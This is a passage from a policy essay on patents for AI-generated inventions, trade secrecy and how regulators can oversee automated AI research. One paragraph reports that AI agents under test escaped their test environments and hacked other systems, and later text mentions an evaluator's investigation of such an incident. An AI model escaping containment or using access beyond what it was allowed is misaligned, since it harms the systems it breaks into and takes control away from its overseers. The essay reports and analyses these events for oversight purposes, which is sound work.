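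- report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days;
- regularly send that office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use.

The duty to report on internal use is the most relevant to automated research, because it applies before a model goes on sale. But the company makes the assessment itself and only has to send a summary. The state can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, a small amount for a company with billions in revenue.

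The European Commission has stronger powers. Since August 2026 it has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their market access and fine their providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models*, 2026). METR gives technical help to the European AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

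The EU's AI Act exempts research, testing and development that take place before a model reaches the market. Bloomberg reported on December 4, 2026, according to Reuters, that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as early as that month. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers think the exemption means the law does not cover such tests, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks* (2026). If they are right, the Commission could inspect a model that customers use but might have no power over a more capable one that a company keeps for its own research.

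In the United States, companies have pledged outside evaluation in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Congress could go further and subpoena Anthropic, as the journalist Kelsey Piper has proposed with Mowshowitz's support. A subpoena would let lawmakers ask for the full METR report and the evidence behind it.

None of these arrangements would cover the solvent firm. If the firm rents its model from an AI company, it is not a frontier developer under California's law, and the EU's main duties on general-purpose models fall on the company that supplies the model. No evaluator works in its offices. A patent might be the only technical document about the project that outsiders read, so the premise is stronger here. But the patent still wouldn't mention the AI. An overseer would learn far more from the supplier's usage logs, if the supplier kept them and had to share them.

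### Trade secrecy as an obstacle

Companies can limit oversight by citing trade secrecy to redact a report, refuse a request or claim a legal exemption. California's Act lets developers redact the documents they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. Developers must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years.

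A company's claim to trade secrecy is hard to judge from outside. Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, argue against accepting such claims at face value, because a company can invoke trade secrecy to hide poor decisions as easily as to protect an invention. They focus mainly on algorithms that make decisions about people, such as the recruitment tool Amazon abandoned after finding it biased against women. They propose that a company should have to explain itself, and possibly disclose more, when its algorithm shows certain patterns of error, which the company can reveal without exposing its methods.

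A similar trigger could work for automated research. If an evaluator found that a company's progress had doubled in speed, or that a model had probably crossed a warning threshold, the company might have to give the redacted evidence to a regulator, but not to the public.

Anthropic said its redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, one of its founders, conceded that they made METR's work harder to check, but said the details could show other laboratories how to go faster. If faster progress is dangerous, the public has some interest in keeping those details from competitors. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in doing so, and a reader who can't see the evidence can't tell which interest led to a particular redaction.

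Either reason would justify keeping the evidence from rivals, but not from a regulator. Trade secret law protects owners against misappropriation, such as theft or breach of confidence, and an official who uses a legal power to demand records does not misappropriate them. The EU's Trade Secrets Directive expressly preserves laws that require owners to disclose secrets to public authorities in the public interest, and the AI Act requires the Commission to protect the secrets it receives.

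American law is similar. *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) concerned data that Monsanto had given the government to register pesticides. The US Supreme Court held that a company that submits secrets knowing how the government may use them can't object to that use later. But where the government had promised confidentiality, breaking the promise could amount to taking the company's property. A law on AI research should therefore state in advance what the regulator may publish.

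Companies can reasonably reply that regulators leak. Officials take jobs in industry, hackers break into government systems, and the recipe for a leading model would be worth stealing. But this is a reason to handle the records carefully. Officials could read the most sensitive ones on the company's premises and equipment, much as METR's staff do.

An overseer also has to know what to ask for. Katyal argues for whistleblower protection as a way around the secrecy of proprietary algorithms. US trade secret law already protects someone who reveals a secret in confidence to an official to report a suspected violation of law. This helps less with automated research, because a researcher may see something alarming that breaks no law. California's Act covers some of these cases by protecting employees who manage these risks when they report a specific and substantial danger.

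### When publication is the danger

Some discoveries are safer kept secret, although the discussion so far has treated disclosure as good for safety. On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced in *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They told the US government before the public, named no algorithms and withheld their methods.

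The companies said that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer American standards designed to withstand quantum computers. Both moved up their own switch to those standards to the first half of 2027. Britain's cybersecurity agency, which the US government had briefed, confirmed that the discovery was valid and concerned algorithms now in use, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026).

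This was some of the most informative evidence about AI capability that anyone could want, and officials received it through a direct report. A patent application would have been a terrible way to deliver it. The enablement requirement would have obliged the applicant to describe a working attack, which the patent office would later have published unless the government had imposed a secrecy order. (An application for a purely mathematical method would probably have failed as an abstract idea anyway.)

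Computer security researchers have dealt with smaller versions of this problem for decades. Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025), in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, describe the usual compromise, coordinated disclosure. Whoever finds a flaw first tells the people who can fix it, then publishes after a delay so that everyone affected knows about it and other designers learn what to avoid. This approach also reflects the risk that someone else may find a flaw that has been hidden but not fixed.

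The cryptography case illustrates that last point. Two companies found weaknesses independently, so a third might too. Keeping the weaknesses secret can't protect the old algorithms for long, but it can give people time to replace them. It's hard to say how much time, and replacing cryptography across the internet takes much longer than correcting one program.

Dangerous biological and chemical findings are harder to handle, because there may be nothing to fix. In *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (2022), Fabio Urbina and colleagues reported that a drug-design model could propose large numbers of highly toxic molecules within hours once they set it to seek toxicity instead of avoiding it. They published the warning but withheld the molecules, so a policymaker could learn that such systems needed safeguards without learning how to make the toxic compounds.

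Researchers can't always warn of a danger without revealing how to produce it, or restrict those details to people who need them. In 2011 a US advisory board asked two scientific journals to leave key details out of papers on bird flu. Some officials hoped to share the full versions with selected researchers, but a World Health Organization meeting concluded that nobody could set up a workable system quickly enough. The board changed its advice after the scientists revised the papers, and the journals published both in 2012. A government that wants to receive dangerous findings from AI research in confidence should set up a channel for them in advance.

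### What to publish and what to report in confidence

Public disclosure helps most when the value of the information depends on many people examining it. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* for publishing as much of the evidence as possible. Cotra thinks companies' safety claims are still too vague to verify, so evaluators should concentrate on producing evidence. If they publish it, other companies can copy safeguards that work, independent scientists can challenge the interpretation, and everyone can judge how good the evaluators are. Rival companies could in theory share safeguards privately, but people who have tried this found it very difficult.

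Those benefits apply to test results, safety policies, evaluators' methods and accounts of past incidents, and they don't require publishing everything. When METR investigated an incident involving OpenAI's agents and the company Hugging Face, it published an appendix on its methods but withheld its prompts and code. Cotra thinks a careful reader could still interpret the findings about as well as she could. *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* similarly calls for laboratories to disclose dangerous capabilities and how they decide whether to build larger models, but acknowledges that transparency sometimes conflicts with security.

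Confidential disclosure is better for information that would let a reader cause harm or copy a product, such as an unfixed flaw, a hazardous recipe or the details of a training method. It is also better for early and uncertain information, because a company may be more willing to tell an official that an internal model has started behaving strangely if the report won't be made public right away.

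METR's finding about the speed of Anthropic's research falls between the two, because the public can use the figure of roughly two and competitors could use the evidence behind it. The redactions protected the evidence but left readers to rely on one evaluator's word. A government office with the power to read the full version could say publicly whether the evidence supports the conclusion, without revealing the evidence. California's Act already requires developers to keep unredacted copies of what they publish, but those copies won't help with oversight until an official has the authority and expertise to read them.

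## Proposals to change the rule and their effect on disclosure

Regulators can demand a company's records without any change to patent law, but that wouldn't let other chemists read about the solvent firm's catalyst. Changing the human-inventor rule might make that information public. Whether the change would be worth its drawbacks depends partly on why anyone needs patents on inventions that a machine produces cheaply.

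### The economic case for patents on AI-generated inventions

The usual reason for granting patents is to reward invention. De Rassenfosse and colleagues argued in 2023 that this reason is weak if a machine can invent at almost no cost, because machines don't need a reward. *Artificial Intelligence and Intellectual Property*, a WIPO working paper, suggests that the problem patents address may have moved to another stage of innovation.

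A company may not pay to build an inventing system if anyone can copy the system's inventions. But it could patent the system itself or charge for access to it, and patents on every invention might bring in far more than is needed to justify building it. Suppose a system costs $1 billion and produces 10,000 inventions. A profit of $100,000 on each would recover the cost. If patents brought in an average of $5 million each, the owner would collect $50 billion.

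The case is stronger for the work that comes after the invention. The gout company's compound may have cost little to design, but few companies will pay for its trials if rivals can sell the same drug as soon as it passes. Patents also help inventors license their work, because buyers can find a published invention and its owner can describe it without fear that the buyers will take it. Owners sell about 12–16% of US patents at some point, according to research that de Rassenfosse and colleagues cite. That share could rise if some firms specialise in running inventing machines and others in making products.

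Their main historical comparison is with US government research before 1980. The government kept title to inventions it funded and granted only non-exclusive licenses, so no licensee could keep competitors out. Companies had licensed fewer than 5% of the patents federal agencies held, compared with 25–30% where the government had let companies keep title. The Bayh-Dole Act of 1980 then let universities patent federally funded inventions and license them exclusively, and their patenting and licensing revenue increased.

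The gap between 5% and 30% probably exaggerates the benefit of exclusive rights. Companies would have been most eager to keep the inventions they expected to sell, leaving the government with less promising ones. Universities' revenue might have grown even without the Act, because biotechnology was expanding.

The comparison is also weak evidence about secrecy, because the government's unlicensed inventions were already in published patents, which any engineer could read. If AI-generated inventions were also published but not turned into products, the public could still learn from them.

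De Rassenfosse and colleagues call their argument an "uneasy case" for patents. Patents also restrict competition and access, and the economists acknowledge they can't say definitively that the benefits outweigh these harms.

De Rassenfosse, Jaffe and Waldfogel (2024), in *Intellectual Property and Creative Machines*, are more confident that a blanket ban on protecting machine output is a mistake. They argue that a ban makes sense only if protection would almost never do more good than harm. They also expect owners to respond to a ban by using their machines in more limited ways and hiding what the machines did, which would keep policymakers from learning how people use AI. Their paper is mainly about copyright, and they base these claims on reasoning rather than data.

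Even if companies need exclusive rights to bring inventions to market, those rights needn't be patents. De Rassenfosse and colleagues imagine a world in which AI has already listed every compound that might treat a disease. Drugs would still need testing even though nobody could invent new ones, so the government might auction the right to develop each compound, much as it auctions radio frequencies. Rai similarly suggests in *The Reliability Response to Patent Law’s AI Challenges* that exclusive rights tied to safety testing may eventually prove more useful than patents. Such rights would suit the gout company, whether a person or an AI invented its compound. They wouldn't give the solvent firm a reason to disclose its process, which it can use without running trials.

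### Seven proposals

By the earlier rough estimate, the human-inventor rule leads firms to keep secret 75 to 225 of every 1,000 AI-generated inventions that they would otherwise patent, and to file for many more under people's names. A reform could lead firms to disclose the inventions they now keep secret, correct the inventorship record on those they already patent, or both. The table shows what each proposal might achieve under the estimate's assumptions.

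| Proposal | Secret inventions it would bring out, per 1,000 | What it would reveal about AI's role | Who would see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the AI system as inventor | Up to 75–225 | The system's name, if firms are candid | Everyone, usually after 18 months |
| Let owners file without naming an inventor | Up to 75–225 | Nothing directly | Everyone, usually after 18 months |
| Leave AI output in the public domain | None, unless a prize pays for publication | Nothing | Nobody new |
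| Create a separate, shorter right | Some of the 75–225 | Which inventions owners register as AI-generated | Everyone |
| Make applicants report AI use | None, and it might push more into secrecy | What AI did in the inventions that firms patent | The patent office, and readers if it publishes the reports |
| Publish inventions to block patents | A few | Usually nothing | Everyone, if they can find the text |
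| Make firms report to a regulator | None | Potentially the most | Officials |

No bill to change the human-inventor rule seems to have come before Congress in 2025 or 2026. The USPTO's main step in those years was its November 2025 guidance, which left the rule in place. In April 2024, the office asked for public comments on how the spread of AI affects the standards for judging whether an invention is new and not obvious.

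### Naming the machine

Abbott, Thaler's lawyer, has long argued that a machine that does the work of an inventor should count as one. The patent would belong to a person or company, since a machine can't use the money. If firms were candid, this reform would do more to correct the inventors named on patents than to bring secret inventions to light, because mislabelled patents far outnumber hidden inventions. But naming the machine would reveal little about it, since the gout company could list "Research System 3" as the inventor without explaining how the system works.

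A common worry is that changing the rule would bring patent offices more applications than they could handle. Something similar happened in the 1990s, when new technology made it easy to sequence fragments of DNA and companies rushed to patent them. The USPTO estimated that one examiner would need more than 90 years to clear the backlog, at a cost that could reach $20 million or more. The office eventually made such patents harder to get by requiring applicants to explain what the underlying gene did.

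De Rassenfosse and colleagues suggest that examiners could use AI too, and that applicants could search for earlier inventions themselves. Neither is a complete answer, because a patent office would need tools as good as those of the best-equipped applicants, and applicants have little reason to search hard for documents that would defeat their own claims.

However, the human-inventor rule does little to prevent a surge in patent applications. A firm with an automated laboratory can already file thousands if a chemist is willing to sign them as inventor. US filings barely grew in fiscal year 2025, so the surge had not happened by then.

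Concentrated ownership is a more lasting problem. A few firms with the best systems could build up enormous collections of patents. Research by Jay Pil Choi and Heiko Gerlach suggests that when one firm's collection grows, its rival has less reason to develop a new product. Overlapping patents also make it expensive to find out whose permission a product needs. Fees that rise with the number of patents a firm holds might limit concentration, though firms could try to avoid them by spreading their patents among subsidiaries.

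### Naming nobody

Congress could instead stop requiring an inventor's name. A US company can generally apply in its own name only if a human inventor has transferred the invention to it or has a duty to do so. Letting owners apply in their own right would mean changing several sections of the Patent Act:

- Sections 100(f) and 100(g) define inventors as individuals, and section 135 uses the same word in its rules on stolen ideas. All three would need a term that includes machines.
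- Section 115 requires the inventor's name and oath. Congress would repeal it and remove the oath from section 116.
- Section 118 would allow an application from anyone who owns the invention, whether or not a human inventor transferred it.

The solvent firm could then patent its process without asking anyone to sign a doubtful oath. A court could no longer strike down the patent because an AI system had supplied the idea, so the firm could also discuss the system openly in papers and at conferences. But it would not have to, and the patent would reveal even less than it does now. A reader would learn who owned the catalyst and how to use it, but not whether a person had any part in finding it.

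Congress has a reasonable chance of changing the rule without a constitutional amendment. Some lawyers might object that the Constitution authorises patents for "inventors", a word that meant people in the eighteenth century. But the appeals courts that rejected Thaler's patent and copyright claims relied on the wording of the statutes and left the constitutional question open.

A smaller change would leave the rule in place but stop courts from invalidating a patent because AI contributed to the invention. Congress could do this by adding a sentence to section 282, which lists the defences in a patent lawsuit. The change would reassure patent owners, but it would also make it safer for a person who had invented nothing to sign the inventor's oath, so the public record would probably become less accurate.

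### AI and the test for obviousness

None of these changes would guarantee the solvent firm a patent, because an invention must also not be obvious. Examiners ask whether a person of ordinary skill in the field could have reached it from what was already known (the prior art). De Rassenfosse and colleagues expect that examiners will eventually have to assume that this hypothetical person uses AI. A microchip design that an ordinary engineer could not reach unaided might then count as obvious because the engineer could reach it with a good AI system.

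The relevant prior art could also grow. Examiners now consider only documents from the inventor's field and other documents that bear on the same problem, because nobody can read everything. An AI system can search far more widely, which would make this limit harder to defend.

Some commentators dismissed the fear expressed in the title of Abbott's 2019 article, *Everything Is Obvious*, as science fiction because AI worked only within limits that people set for it. That reply is weaker now that METR has found AI's time horizons growing quickly. It is also hard to define an ordinary AI system. A human inventor may have a flash of insight that equally skilled colleagues would not, but if one AI system finds a catalyst, an examiner may struggle to explain why a similar system wouldn't.

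A stricter obviousness test would deny patents on human inventions as well as AI-generated ones, so secrecy could grow even if Congress abolished the human-inventor rule. The effect may be limited, because if ordinary AI systems can find an invention, rivals will probably find it too, and it won't stay secret. Inventions that firms could hide for decades are mostly ones an ordinary system can't reproduce, such as a catalyst that depends on years of private test results, and these should still pass the test.

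The test also gives firms a reason unrelated to inventorship to hide AI's role. US law doesn't deny a patent merely because of how someone made the invention. But a competitor could use the gout company's records to argue that any laboratory with a similar system would have found the compound in a week.

### The public domain

Gabison proposes in *Who Holds the Right to Exclude for Machine Work Products?* that everyone be free to use AI-generated inventions. He considers four possible owners: the system's creator, its buyer, the person who operates it and the system itself. Giving any one of them the right to exclude weakens the incentives of others. If the creator owned every invention, for example, a chemical firm would have less reason to buy the system.

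Gabison argues that his approach would also produce the fewest patent applications and lawsuits, and would spare courts from deciding whether a person had done 51% of the inventive work. The last point is doubtful, because a court would still have to decide whether AI had made an invention before declaring it free for anyone to use.

The larger problem for disclosure is that putting an invention in the public domain lets people use it once they know about it, but doesn't require the owner to reveal it. The solvent firm's process is already close to this position under US law, and the firm can keep it secret. Gabison himself thinks AI could help companies make their secrets harder to copy.

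He suggests that governments could add other incentives, such as prizes. In 1714 the British Parliament offered a reward for a practical way to find longitude at sea. A modern prize could require the winner to publish both the invention and an account of the AI system behind it, which would reveal more than a patent does. Prizes should work well for goals that many people share, such as a new antibiotic. They are less suited to something like a cheaper solvent process, because a government may not know that such a process is possible or what it is worth.

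### A shorter right

Gabison also discusses a compromise in which AI-generated inventions would receive protection for a shorter term and at a higher price. How short the term could be depends on what the owner would gain from secrecy.

In the earlier model, the solvent firm preferred its secret, worth 0.50 of the permanent profit, to a patent that was useful for only five years. A right with an 80% chance of surviving in court would be worth as much as the secret if it lasted just under ten years.

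Firms could also falsely name a human inventor instead of taking the shorter right. If owners would lose only 5% of ordinary patents over doubts about the inventor, falsely naming a chemist would be worth 0.66, and an unscrupulous firm would choose that over a ten-year right worth 0.51. If such doubts reduced the chance of keeping a patent to 30%, naming the chemist would be worth only 0.26, and the shorter right would be more attractive. The proposal therefore works best if courts are tough on false claims of human invention, but they have not yet had occasion to be.

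De Rassenfosse and colleagues also worry that industries would lobby for special treatment of their own, and that a company developing a vaccine might choose between pharmacologists and AI based on which would get it the better right. They add that the TRIPS agreement requires patents to last at least 20 years, so the new right might have to be something other than a patent.

One proposal would let owners of AI systems choose between a faster route to a patent and the ordinary one. A firm could ask the patent office to certify its AI system as a reliable source of new and non-obvious inventions. Later applications for that system's inventions would go through quickly, but the patents might expire sooner, or the owner might have to license them on fair terms. The firm could still use the slower, ordinary route for its best inventions.

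Certification could reveal more about AI than the other changes to patent rights, because the office would examine the system as well as its inventions. Under the proposal, examiners could check a system regularly and after any major change, which would give officials a record of how well it invented and how quickly it was improving. But fast approval would make it easier for a few firms to build up huge collections of patents, so the proposal pairs speed with weaker rights.

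### Making applicants report AI's role

The most direct way to correct the patent record is to ask applicants what the AI did. Ebrahim, in *Artificial Intelligence Inventions & Patent Disclosure*, describes a "non-detection problem" in which nobody can tell from an invention whether AI produced it. Ebrahim proposes fuller disclosure, with incentives for applicants and deposits of data.

Rai collected patents on drugs that companies had probably found with AI, and these contained almost nothing about how the companies had used it. She thinks applicants may fear that such information would endanger their patents. Her findings are better evidence than the economists' prediction that firms would hide AI's role, but they can't show how many companies stayed silent from fear and how many had no reason to mention it.

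A patent office could use a short form to ask applicants which system they used, who or what first proposed the claimed invention, how many candidates the system generated and how much computing it took. Completing the form would be a very small burden. Depositing training data would be a much larger one and might give away a company's most valuable asset.

But if the human-inventor rule stayed as it is, a company that answered honestly could lose its patent. The gout company would have to admit that its system designed the compound, lie to the patent office, or keep the compound secret for as long as it could. Ebrahim accepts that fuller disclosure may lead some inventors to choose secrecy.

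Rai proposes protecting applicants who report careful use of AI from challenges over inventorship and obviousness. She wants applicants to show that their results are scientifically reliable, and thinks this would require only modest adjustments to the law, not new legislation. Courts might disagree about inventorship, since a promise from the USPTO can't override the Patent Act. Congress could settle the matter by requiring applicants to report their use of AI and allowing them to file without naming an inventor, which would leave honest applicants with much less to lose.

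De Rassenfosse and colleagues think that a disclosure requirement could start before any wider reform, and that economists need the data to study AI-generated inventions at all. They also recommend testing patent reforms with randomised trials. The USPTO could, for example, offer a confidential form to half of a random group of applicants and a public one to the rest, and see which group reported more AI use. If it published totals from the forms every few months, readers would see broad trends without waiting 18 months for each application to be published.

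### Publishing to block patents

People can use AI to publish inventions on a vast scale to stop others from patenting them. *The Library of Babel for Prior Art* (Yordy, 2021) describes two projects, All Prior Art and Cloem, that use software to generate written descriptions of huge numbers of possible inventions. All Prior Art publishes its descriptions to try to make the ideas unpatentable.

Mass publication adds many pages to the public record but little knowledge. A description of a useful catalyst doesn't help chemists if it goes unnoticed among millions of lines of nonsense. The description might still defeat a later patent, because a document can count as prior art without explaining how to use the invention, and examiners presume that the document describes the invention well enough for someone to make it. Yordy therefore expects mass publication to push some inventors towards secrecy.

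He would end that presumption and count a text as prior art only if someone had recognised the invention in it. A firm's published test results for its catalyst would still block later patents, but a random list of chemicals would not. Stanford Law School's *Patent Disclosures in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* reports a similar concern from Lisa Ouellette and two co-authors, who warn that AI will lead examiners to reject good applications because of earlier AI-written texts that don't really disclose the invention. They also expect more patents on badly described inventions, and see a chance to raise standards for both patent applications and the texts used to reject them.

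### Reporting to a regulator

A government could leave patent law alone and require companies to report directly on their automated research. California already requires large AI developers to submit summaries of some risks. A broader law could also cover firms that use AI systems to invent, and have each firm report how many inventions the systems produced, how many people worked on them and how many the firm kept secret. Officials could have this information within months, including for inventions that nobody tried to patent.

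The public would see none of this unless the regulator published totals, and even then other chemists would not learn about the catalyst. A duty on every firm that uses AI in research would also give officials too much paperwork about pumps and solvents. A spending threshold would help, though it could miss a small laboratory working on something dangerous. To catch such a laboratory, the regulator might do better to require reports from AI suppliers, which can see unusual use across many customers.

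If the gout company told a regulator that its system had designed the compound without help, a competitor might also demand that report in court and use it to attack the patent. This risk would give companies a reason to write vague reports. Congress could remove the risk by barring such reports from patent lawsuits, but patent owners could then tell the regulator that a machine had invented something while still naming a chemist as the inventor at the patent office.
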